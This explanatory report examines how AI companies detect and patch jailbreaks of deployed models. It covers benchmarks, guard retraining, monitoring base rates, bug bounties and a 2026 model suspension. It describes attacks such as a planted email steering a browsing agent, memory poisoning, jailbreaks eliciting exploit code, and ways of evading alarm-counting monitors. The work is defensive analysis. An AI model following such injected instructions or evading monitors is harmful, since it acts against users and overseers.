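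The generated prompts account for much of the fine-tuned guard's success. In a separate experiment, again with one observed example per strategy, the researchers varied how many prompts they generated. Averaged over the known strategies and the variants, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 12% with no generated prompts to about 1.3% when the researchers attempted to generate 1,000 per strategy. Without generated prompts, they repeated the single example to keep the training set the same size, so the improvement came from variety and not from extra training.

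Other methods gained less from generated prompts. Attack success rates against regular expressions and the embedding classifier roughly halved. The defensive suffix did better than the fine-tuned guard without generated prompts, but it hardly improved with them and ended up doing worse than the guard. A company that couldn't generate data might therefore reasonably choose a defense other than the fine-tuned guard.

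The quality of the model that wrote the prompts mattered less than the number of prompts. The researchers tried models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Going from the weakest to the strongest cut attack success against the fine-tuned guard by about 40%, though the decline wasn't steady. Attack success against the other methods barely changed.

### Why the refusal rate has to stay the same

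A guard that blocks every prompt has an attack success rate of zero, and some published defenses come close to blocking everything. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defenses, includes a test in which five defenses stopped every attack. One refused 17.6% of harmless requests, and the other four refused between 47% and 100%. The undefended model refused 8% of harmless requests and let through only 2.5% of the attacks, so most people would probably prefer it to any of the five.

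Retraining can have the same effect less visibly. Training on thousands of new attacks may raise a guard's scores for all prompts, including harmless ones. At the old threshold, the guard would then block more of everything, and the lower attack success rate would make it look as if the guard had learned to recognize attacks. Peng and colleagues dealt with this by moving the threshold after training until the system refused the same share of harmless prompts in the training data as before. The refusal rate on new WildChat prompts rose only slightly, so the guard must have become better at telling attacks from harmless prompts, at least the kind in WildChat.

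The researchers note that some of the improvement may have come from the guard learning what WildChat users typically ask, because the training data included WildChat prompts, which Llama Guard 2 had probably never seen before. If the guard wrongly blocked fewer of those prompts, it could block more attacks at the same overall refusal rate. A company could get a similar benefit by training on its own users' prompts, but that improvement would not be a response to the jailbreak.

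WildChat is also a fairly easy test. The benchmark's prompts had been filtered for inappropriate content, so they probably included few questions like those a virologist or a security researcher might ask. A patch could block many more of those questions without changing the refusal rate on WildChat much.

### What the benchmark assumes

Peng and colleagues assume that offline monitoring can recognize a successful jailbreak afterwards. In the benchmark, the judge model does this, and they treat its verdicts as correct. A real company would miss some jailbreaks and mislabel others.

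The attackers in the benchmark also don't adapt to the defense. The researchers chose the variants themselves, and no one searched the retrained guard for attacks it still missed. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who knew how the defense worked might design attacks around its weaknesses. Lowd and Meek's experiment on retrained spam filters had the same limitation. The 93.6% is therefore better evidence about attackers who make an obvious change to a known jailbreak than about those who keep experimenting until something works.

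The benchmark also trains the guard on all six strategies in one round. In deployment, the strategies would appear months apart, and the guard would have to learn each new one without forgetting the earlier ones.

Peng and colleagues list four factors that would decide how well rapid response works in practice:

- How soon the company finds out about a jailbreak. It can pay people to report jailbreaks, and it can monitor use. Monitoring helps most if the majority of people who find jailbreaks are harmless and use the same methods as the dangerous ones.
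- How soon it can respond. This takes clear procedures and a fast way to develop, test and release updates. Some future attacks may also be harder to fix than the six in the benchmark.
- How much harm a single failure does. The company has more time if an attacker needs a long series of answers, or if people usually try out a new jailbreak on something minor, such as making the model swear, before they use it for anything dangerous.
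- How well the method generalizes from the examples to what attackers try next.

A company has a good deal of control over its monitoring, release process and choice of method, but far less over how much an attacker can do with one answer, which the benchmark does not measure.

### Later methods

Jailbreaks have remained a problem for many models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) found that they raised the average share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. Three of the systems it covers, however, gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks than to plain requests. Since 2024, researchers have tried to reduce the resources needed to adapt safeguards to new attacks and to automate more of the work.

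*Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids retraining. In Safety Context Retrieval, the defender keeps a collection of 50,000 harmful requests, each paired with a suitable refusal, and adds some examples of a new jailbreak when it appears. For every incoming prompt, the system finds the most similar entries, usually four, and places them before the prompt in the main model's input. The method resembles Peng and colleagues' few-shot guard, except that the examples go to the model that writes the answer.

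Chen and colleagues tested it on three small models with 100 examples of each new attack. Two of the three attacks came from RapidResponseBench, and their average success rates fell from 58.3% to 9.7% and from 53.4% to 20.4%. The average for the third, a translation attack, fell from 13.3% to zero. For two of the attacks, the search found the right kind of example nearly every time once the collection held 8 to 16 of them. But one attack still succeeded in nearly a third of attempts against one model, so being given the right examples doesn't always make a model refuse.

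Chen and colleagues criticize rapid response because frequent fine-tuning of language models is expensive and can make them forget things. This criticism applies less to Peng and colleagues' best method, which retrains only the guard. Retrieval also adds overhead. In one test it doubled the memory required and increased the running time by two-thirds. Chen and colleagues checked that the models still did about as well on coding, mathematics and general knowledge, but not whether they refused more harmless requests on sensitive subjects. Their results are hard to compare with Peng and colleagues' without that figure.

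Other researchers have tried to detect new attacks automatically. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, worked with an Australian toll-road company that had a customer service chatbot. They first tested Llama Guard, which blocked 72% of plainly worded harmful requests but only 12 to 50% of the same requests in three kinds of jailbreak it had not trained on. They then built a very small guard that also looks for unusual prompts. It converts each prompt x into a list of numbers, f(x), and measures the distance from the average of a known group of prompts, μ:

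d(x) = √((f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ))

Σ describes how much prompts normally vary in each direction, so a difference counts more where prompts are usually alike. The guard calculates a prompt's distance to the known safe prompts and to the known unsafe prompts. If the smaller distance is greater than that of 99% of the training data, the guard treats the prompt as a new attack and learns from it.

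This check found 95.5% of the jailbreaks in a test with ten kinds of attack. The guard then learned from them one prompt at a time. It reached its best performance after two updates for the median kind of attack, but needed more for encoded requests and requests in a language with little training data, up to 38 in the slowest case.

These results are impressive, but Yang and colleagues did not test the guard on harmless prompts in unusual formats. A guard that had learned to block anything unusual would have done just as well in their experiment. All the ordinary prompts in the guard's training data were under 100 characters long, so it might treat a long, harmless question as unusual.

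The detector can also make the opposite mistake and miss new threats. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AdaptiveGuard on six threats from the customer traffic of Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. The detector flagged no examples of two new kinds of harmful misinformation, because the prompts were worded like any others. It flagged only 20 to 60% of the examples of the other four threats.

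Some systems keep learning while they are in use. *Test-Time Immunization* (2025) describes a system that stores each jailbreak it detects with a refusal and fine-tunes the main model on these pairs. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) proposes a detector that retrains at intervals on its own labels. *Membrane* (2026) describes a system that stores what it learns in a searchable memory, and tests it more realistically than RapidResponseBench does. In this test, a new attack arrives as a stream of prompts, and the system must judge each one before learning from it, so its early mistakes count. Learning reduced the success rates of the three most difficult attacks by 39.4, 18.8 and 13.5 percentage points compared with a version whose memory stayed fixed. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) warns that if a system writes to its own memory unchecked, an attacker can plant entries that keep affecting it in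 later sessions.

Generated data can also train a static defense, as it did for Sharma and colleagues. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025) describes a model trained to disguise harmful requests in many ways, to provide training data for a guard in advance. This can help against the first user of a new jailbreak, when rapid response has no examples to use, but only if the disguises resemble the attacker's.

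The most complete system of this kind, built by Ming and colleagues at Sangfor, has updated a commercial guard since April 2026. Staff confirm a new threat and supply a description with at least 30 examples. Several language models then write about 4,000 training items, half harmful and half harmless. When the threat is a new jailbreak technique, the models disguise harmless requests in the same way, so that the guard does not learn to treat the disguise itself as dangerous. Peng and colleagues used ordinary conversations as their harmless examples, which gave their guard little chance to learn that disguised requests can be harmless.

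Next, the system has the current guard classify every item eight times. It keeps all the items the guard gets wrong or is unsure about, and a smaller share of the rest. It trains a new guard from scratch on these items and those kept from earlier rounds. The new guard goes into service only if it handles the new threat well and is not much worse than the current guard on any old threat.

The table shows the original guard and the retrained guard on two of the threats.

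| Threat | Harmful items caught, before | After | Harmless items blocked, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 42.6% | 98.9% | 17.8% | 1.5% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 97.4% | 97.7% | 66.9% | 1.7% |

The original guard caught nearly all the role-play jailbreaks, but only because it also blocked two-thirds of harmless role-play. Counting only the attacks caught would therefore have shown almost no benefit from retraining it.

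An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours for the same job. These figures don't include the time before the threat was noticed. In its first two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without further help. So far it handles only single requests and single exchanges, not attacks spread over a conversation.

The exception was an attack in a language with little training data. Ming and colleagues explain that the models writing the examples were weak in that language, so the guard learned from poor examples. After two failed rounds, staff took over. Examples from user reports would not have had this problem, since the attackers would have written them.

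## How AI companies have patched deployed safeguards

Anthropic adopted rapid response about six months after Peng and colleagues proposed it. In May 2025, the company released Claude Opus 4 with a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. Anthropic's policy requires these protections for any model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. The company had not established that Opus 4 was such a model, but it could not rule this out and wanted practice with the protections before a model clearly needed them.

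In addition to safeguards, ASL-3 requires the company to show that it will find and fix jailbreaks "promptly enough" to keep them from meaningfully increasing an attacker's ability to cause a catastrophe. The policy doesn't give a number of days.

### Anthropic's plan for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic trained Opus 4's guard classifiers with the method that Sharma and colleagues developed. The constitution used in training sorts uses of the model into prohibited ones, clearly permissible ones, and ones that may be legitimate but could also help someone build a weapon. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons, which left most users unaffected. Anthropic thinks this narrow scope also gives people less reason to look for jailbreaks, especially since organizations with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption.

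When someone finds a jailbreak, staff first judge how urgent it is. They consider whether it is public, how many kinds of questions it works on, and how much it degrades the answers. They also weigh the resources each possible fix would take and how it would affect legitimate users.

The company planned to use jailbreak proliferation for quick repairs. It tested the method on about 16,000 prompts that human testers had written while attacking an earlier guarded model. Staff divided the prompts by date, generated variants of the attacks in the earlier half, and trained a guard on them. On the later half, the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. This test is in one respect more realistic than RapidResponseBench, because people wrote the later attacks while trying to get past a real guard. But, as in that benchmark, nobody attacked the guard after it was retrained.

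The retrained guard also blocked more harmless questions. On a set of graduate-level biology questions, its false positive rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. This increase affects specialists, and a test on everyday conversations, such as those in WildChat, could easily miss it. Anthropic expected to lower the false positive rate by adding harmless advanced biology to the training data.

Training takes up very little of the repair time. Staff needed 30 to 40 minutes to create a new guard and one to two hours to evaluate it, not much longer than Hotmail took to train a spam filter in 2007. Deploying the new guard could then take days, which helps explain why Anthropic allowed 1 to 10 days for this kind of repair.

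Anthropic also forecast that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. The result depends on how often new jailbreaks appear and how quickly staff patch them. If each patch took ten days, the forecast would hold only if such jailbreaks appeared at most once every 50 to 100 days. With one-day patches, they could appear every 5 to 10 days. If they turned out to be more common, Anthropic planned to consider more expensive measures, such as larger guards or more layers of them.

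### OpenAI's repairs

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a remediation team handles every vulnerability the company learns of after launching ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. The team checks that it can reproduce the jailbreak and that the automated monitors missed it. Then it may patch the monitors, update the content policy and safety tests, or decide that the main model needs retraining. OpenAI promises to patch all universal jailbreaks but gives no deadline.

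The monitors work in two stages. A fast classifier picks out content related to biology, and a slower model, which reasons before it answers, decides whether the user may see it. OpenAI tested the slower model on deliberately difficult examples, including jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version. It caught 84% of the material it should have blocked, but 35% of what it flagged was acceptable.

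OpenAI has published more about the repairs it made with government testers. From May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) attacked prototypes of OpenAI's biological safeguards, and attacked again after OpenAI strengthened them. In four rounds, the institute found seven universal jailbreaks, and OpenAI patched them all. The two teams met about once a week through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and the institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Only some of the repairs involved training a classifier. Others corrected product settings that let harmful content in or out without any monitor checking it, a problem that retraining a monitor would not have fixed.

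Unlike real attackers, the institute's testers could read the monitors' reasoning and OpenAI's internal policy, and OpenAI had turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Even so, by the end they needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and they set off many warnings while developing one. OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user before that user succeeded. The patches seem to have made attacks harder, though OpenAI gives no figures for the effort needed before and after. Much of this work was on prototypes, so slow repairs there did not give outside attackers more time.

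The shortest repair time OpenAI has reported is one business day. In July 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT agent after its release. CAISI found two security flaws and combined them with an attack on the AI model itself. The combined attack worked about half the time, letting the testers take over the computer session the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI does not describe the fix, but the flaws were partly in ordinary software, so the repair time is weak evidence of how quickly a company can retrain a guard.

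OpenAI has also tried to find attacks before outsiders do. Its Atlas browser includes an agent that reads web pages and emails and acts on the user's behalf. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in that material, hoping the agent will follow them. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user is the victim rather than the attacker, but the company faces the same choice between preventing attacks and patching them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained by trial and error to invent such attacks. Before settling on an attack, the model tests it in a simulator that shows how the agent would reason and act, then revises it. OpenAI doesn't show outsiders the agent's full reasoning, so its model learns more from each failed attack than outsiders can.

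This automated attacker found a new class of attacks. In one demonstration, a planted email caused the agent to send a resignation letter instead of the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. OpenAI retrained the agent's main model on the new attacks and strengthened the safeguards around it. By December 22, 2025, it had sent the update to all Atlas users. OpenAI calls this process a "rapid response loop", although it did not wait for a real attack. The company expects to keep doing this for years because it thinks prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

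### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards were meant to stop users from using the model's dangerous abilities. In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards.

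Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way around the safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon notified Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

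On June 12 officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to either fix the jailbreak or remove the models, according to Herrera and Nolan, though a source at Anthropic told Axios that the officials simply demanded it take them down. At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received an export control order that required government approval before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the government had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model.

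Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by June 14, but the talks ended two days later without an agreement. On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

By then Anthropic had worked with the government to train a new guard, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that the model may still give some information in a very small fraction of cases, though not in enough detail to help an attacker. It doesn't report how often the guard blocks altered versions of the technique, which are the harder test of a patch, or how many more harmless coding requests the guard flags. When the guard blocks a request, the user sees a notice, and Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers instead.

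The controls lasted 18 days, longer than Anthropic's 2025 estimate for adjusting a guard. But the company has not said when the new guard was ready, and some of the delay came from negotiation and official review. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The 2025 plan had not included outside approval of a patch. Anthropic has since promised to share the guards it builds in response to significant jailbreaks, so the government can test them independently.

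### How serious was the jailbreak?

Officials believed the jailbreak exposed abilities that Anthropic itself had called too dangerous for the public. They said the workaround gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. If so, anyone with a Fable 5 account who learned the technique could have used it to plan serious attacks, and waiting several days for an ordinary patch would have been hard to defend.

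They also objected to how Anthropic had responded. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the risk and refused to fix the jailbreak (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). A senior official quoted by IAPP called the export controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and had received no details in the first call.

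The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the controls. Albergotti reports that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. If the suspicion did play a part, the severity of the government's response is weaker evidence of how serious the jailbreak was.

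Anthropic argued that Fable 5 had done nothing special. On the day of the order, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the findings as a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities. The company later gave the same tasks to other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the single exploit could reproduce it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response was far out of line with the findings.

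The comparison with weaker models is better evidence than anything the officials made public, since anyone with the report could repeat it. It mostly shows that the outputs in the report gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, not whether the same technique could have drawn something more dangerous out of Fable 5. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no unique abilities, and that CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Still, the safeguards failed to block exploit development, which Anthropic's later description of them classes as high-risk work they should block, even though it is also a normal part of professional security testing.

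### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The two sides had no agreed way to judge a jailbreak's severity. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. Staff score each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is expert-level or greatly speeds up experts |
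| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public or very easy to find |

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, labeled none, low, medium, high and critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Staff can raise the result but not lower it. They might raise it if the model had revealed a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, if the company had no quick way to fix the jailbreak, or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with another one.

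If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the assessment ends and the jailbreak is rated level 0, however easy it is to use. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

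A jailbreak's level can therefore change while the model and the technique stay the same. It falls when a rival releases a model that can do the same thing openly, and rises if a secret technique leaks. A company using the scale would have to keep reassessing jailbreaks it had decided not to fix immediately.

Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide how fast to respond, but it has published a response time only for the most severe class, which would include a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banking systems. The company would begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as staff had confirmed the severity, but it has not committed to a deadline for finishing the work. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports day and night.

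The scale alone would not have settled the dispute in June. If Anthropic was right about the weaker models, the Amazon jailbreak would have scored zero for capability gain and so been level 0. Officials who believed that it unlocked Mythos's full abilities would have given it a high score for capability gain. To agree, both sides would have had to run the same tests or accept the results of someone who had.

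A score also can't speed up a repair until the company knows about the jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them.

### Taking a model offline

Email providers did not have the option of a shutdown like Fable 5's. When spammers got past Hotmail's filter, Hotmail had to keep accepting email while it trained a new filter. Spam came from computers all over the world, and refusing every message in the meantime would have harmed its users far more than the spam did.

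A company that runs a model only on computers it controls can turn the model off. Anthropic turned off Fable 5 within five hours of receiving the order, and after that nobody could use the jailbreak against it, including anyone who had discovered it and kept quiet. The public could have used the jailbreak for less than four days, even though the repaired model took almost three weeks to return. Withdrawing a model can therefore end the danger before a patch exists, but not if people have already downloaded the model.

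But everyone else loses the model too. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, nearly all of whom presumably had nothing to do with cyberattacks. Organizations that had been using Mythos 5 to secure their software also lost access, though the Amazon jailbreak had involved only Fable 5. According to Fortune (2026), the order also alarmed politicians abroad and strengthened calls for countries to develop their own AI. The controls threatened Anthropic's whole business just after it had filed to go public. Their legal basis was also doubtful. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the government was relying on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

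These drawbacks are too serious for a company to withdraw a model every time someone finds a jailbreak. Many security experts think all current models can be jailbroken in some way, and Anthropic argued that a general rule of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop companies from releasing new ones. Withdrawal makes more sense for a jailbreak near the top of the severity scale.

The benefit of taking a model offline also depends on what attackers can use instead. In July 2026 the research organization FAR.AI estimated the cost of jailbreaking four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held up, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Withdrawing a well-guarded model does little good if an attacker can get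 the same help from a poorly guarded one. It helps most when the withdrawn model can do something dangerous that the others can't.

A company can also disable part of what a model does. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent them to a less capable model instead. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but refining the safeguard first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. An update on August 7, 2026 cut the number of biology requests sent to the less capable model by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went there, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

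In principle, Anthropic could have handled the Amazon jailbreak the same way, by sending all cybersecurity requests to a weaker model until the new guard was ready. Users would have lost much less than from a shutdown. But once the government restricted who could use Fable 5 for any purpose, blocking one subject was no longer enough.

Anthropic later relaxed the cybersecurity guards as well. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the newer version's cybersecurity guards produce 60% fewer false positives. Part of the reduction comes from a rule change that lets users ask the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. Most of what Fable 5 had done for the Amazon researchers in June was find vulnerabilities.

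## Can the defender notice an attack and close the gap in time?

The exposure window has two parts:

exposure window = time to notice the attack + time to build and deploy a patch

AI companies have mostly published figures for how long patching takes once they notice an attack, such as Anthropic's 1 to 10 days for adjusting a guard. Noticing the attack could take much longer. If a company takes 60 days to notice an attack and 10 to patch it, the gap stays open for 70 days. Patching it in one day would shorten that time by 13%, while noticing the attack in half the time would shorten it by 43%.

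### Why spam was easy to notice

Spammers sent their messages in bulk, mostly to people who didn't want them, so any large mailing reached many people willing to report it. If only one recipient in a thousand pressed the spam button, a mailing to a million people still produced a thousand reports.

A jailbreaker asked for the harmful answer and has no reason to report it. The people it might eventually harm are not part of the conversation, and may learn of it only when the attack happens. (Prompt injection is more like spam in this respect, because the victim may notice that an agent has done something strange.)

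Random checks would not help much either. If half of all mail is spam, Hotmail's 100,000 daily volunteers could supply about 50,000 examples of it a day. But if ten of an AI company's 10 million daily conversations are malicious, a daily random sample of 100,000 would include one about every ten days. The company therefore has to flag suspicious conversations automatically, and most of those it flags will be harmless.

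### Ten conversations in ten million

The table compares an email filter with a monitor for AI conversations. Both wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless items, and we generously assume that both catch every harmful one.

| | Email | AI conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Total per day | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Harmful | 5,000,000 | 10 |
| Harmful and flagged | 5,000,000 | 10 |
| Harmless but flagged | 5,000 | About 10,000 |
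| Share of flagged items that are harmful | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The two systems are equally accurate, but harmful items are far rarer in the second column. In general, the share of flagged items that are harmful is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of all items that are harmful, t is the share of harmful items that the system catches, and f is the false positive rate. When one conversation in a million is malicious, half of the alarms will be real only if f is also about one in a million. That is a thousand times lower than the rate in the table.

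An email provider can move everything its filter flags to the spam folder, but an AI company that banned every flagged user would ban about a thousand innocent people for each attacker. If staff instead spent five minutes checking each flagged conversation, the company would need more than 100 people working full time to get through each day's flags.

The company can do much better by counting alarms per user. Anthropic expects a non-expert building a weapon to need dozens of answers, which gives a monitor many chances. Suppose that the 10 million conversations come from 200,000 users with 50 each, that one user has all ten malicious ones, and that the monitor catches each of those only half the time. Staff investigate anyone with three or more alarms. The number of innocent users who reach three by chance is about

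200,000 × 19,600 × 0.001³ × 0.999⁴⁷ ≈ 4

where 19,600 is the number of ways to choose three conversations out of 50. The attacker reaches three alarms with a probability of about 95%. Staff would then have about five accounts to investigate instead of 10,000 conversations.

Real monitors would do worse than this, because some users trigger false alarms more often than others. A virologist, for example, might set off the monitor every working day. An attacker could also spread the questions over several accounts, and counting alarms does not stop someone who gets everything they need in one conversation.

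### Searching stored conversations

Offline monitoring is the closest substitute for the spam button because it can find a jailbreak that nobody has reported, provided that the stored answer looks harmful. It will miss answers with innocent wording, and a jailbreak that gets past the guard may get past the monitor too. To find out how often this happens, Anthropic planned to run its monitors on the conversations of people it pays to attack the guards.

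A monitor also can't search conversations that the company hasn't kept. Anthropic described its offline monitoring in 2025 as "subject to retention and privacy constraints". Some business customers had zero data retention, meaning the company did not store their prompts and answers. In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering this for its newest models. It now keeps prompts and answers from those models for at least 30 days by default, then deletes them unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires keeping them longer. Customers who already had zero retention could keep it for older models.

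Anthropic has since relaxed the rule by temporarily offering zero data retention to eligible organizations that use Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 in their own internal applications. It plans to move them to a system that combines automated monitoring with the option to store the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. These organizations are probably less likely than anonymous users to build weapons, but a rogue employee or someone with a stolen password could still misuse their access.

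Even keeping conversations for 30 days is short compared with the projects that worry Anthropic most, which could take months. When someone reports a new jailbreak, staff can search old conversations to see who has already used it. If an attacker first used it 60 days ago and then stopped, the evidence may be gone. Keeping everything for a year would solve this, but it would reduce the privacy of millions of people who have done nothing wrong.

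### Paying people to report jailbreaks

Software companies have long run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. AI companies now run them for jailbreaks. In July 2026, OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak in biology from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). To earn it, researchers must find a jailbreak that defeats a fixed set of biosafety challenges, though OpenAI may pay smaller sums for partial successes. Anthropic offered $1,500 to $26,000 in 2025, paying more for jailbreaks that worked on more questions and drew better answers.

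The rewards are modest compared with those in ordinary software security. OpenAI will pay up to $172,000 for an exceptional security flaw (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The security company Gray Swan has also offered $300,000 in contest prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

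Anthropic calculated that its top reward of $26,000 would pay $520 an hour to a skilled tester who needed 50 hours, the average time for people who succeeded in an earlier public challenge. But of the 339 people who got past the safeguards on the first question in that challenge, only four got answers to all eight. If each of the four had received $26,000, the average across all 339 would have been about $307. Most people who look for universal jailbreaks therefore need some other motive, such as curiosity or reputation.

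Bounties find jailbreaks that skilled people are willing to report and that fit the program's rules. They are less likely to find narrow jailbreaks, which earn little, or those in subjects the program doesn't cover. They will rarely attract someone who wants to keep using the jailbreak.

Joining a program can also take effort. OpenAI requires an application and a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) explains that the company limited its program to invited researchers so that staff could give timely feedback. Anthropic later began accepting reports of biology jailbreaks seen on public forums. Its open bounty for software flaws excludes jailbreaks, which it asks people to email to a separate address. After the Amazon incident, it opened another program for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. These channels address part of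 Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint that researchers have no reliable way to report what they find, although a newcomer still has to work out which one to use.

### Watching forums and sharing between companies

Anthropic also hires outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. This should find the most widely used attacks quickly, because thousands of people can already look them up, but it will miss jailbreaks that circulate only in small private groups.

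The same firms look for stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. A thief with a key from an organization exempt from Anthropic's guards might not need a jailbreak. Anthropic would then have to cancel the key, because retraining the guard would not help.

Companies can also warn each other. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, announced a voluntary agreement to share information about jailbreaks and other threats. Members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum has also alerted researchers at other member companies when one member published jailbreaks, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

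Sharing can help every company after the first notice an attack sooner. If an attacker uses a jailbreak on one model in March and on another in April, the second company may already have a patch. But one company has to notice the attack before it can warn the others, and the agreement initially covered only members. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) plans to try sharing with other AI companies and wants clearer legal protection for companies that take part.

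A warning helps only the companies that act on it, and FAR.AI's tests showed how much safeguards differ between companies. Alongside those results, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposed a minimum standard for safeguards, consisting only of defenses that at least some leading developers already use. Without such a standard, an attacker blocked by a new patch at one company can try a competitor.

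### A jailbreak that nobody reports

The argument that defenders will notice attacks in time depends largely on well-meaning people finding jailbreaks first. Anthropic forecast how rarely highly effective universal jailbreaks would be available, but the forecast covers only publicly known ones. The company considers private jailbreaks less of a threat because an attacker working alone would have to find one well before all the bounty hunters, independent testers and people who post jailbreaks online.

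Buying a jailbreak would also be difficult. The seller would have to find it equally early and sell it only to people who would keep it secret, since any customer could report it to Anthropic, perhaps for a reward. The buyer would also risk getting caught. Anthropic acknowledges that the argument weakens if jailbreaks sell for more than the bounty pays, and says it may raise its rewards if it sees signs of this.

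The events of June 2026 give the premise some support. Before Fable 5's release, governments, outside organizations and company staff attacked its safeguards for thousands of hours, and Anthropic reported that none of them had found a universal jailbreak. Amazon researchers soon found a narrower way to bypass the safeguards. They were well-meaning and, as far as anyone knows, the first to do so.

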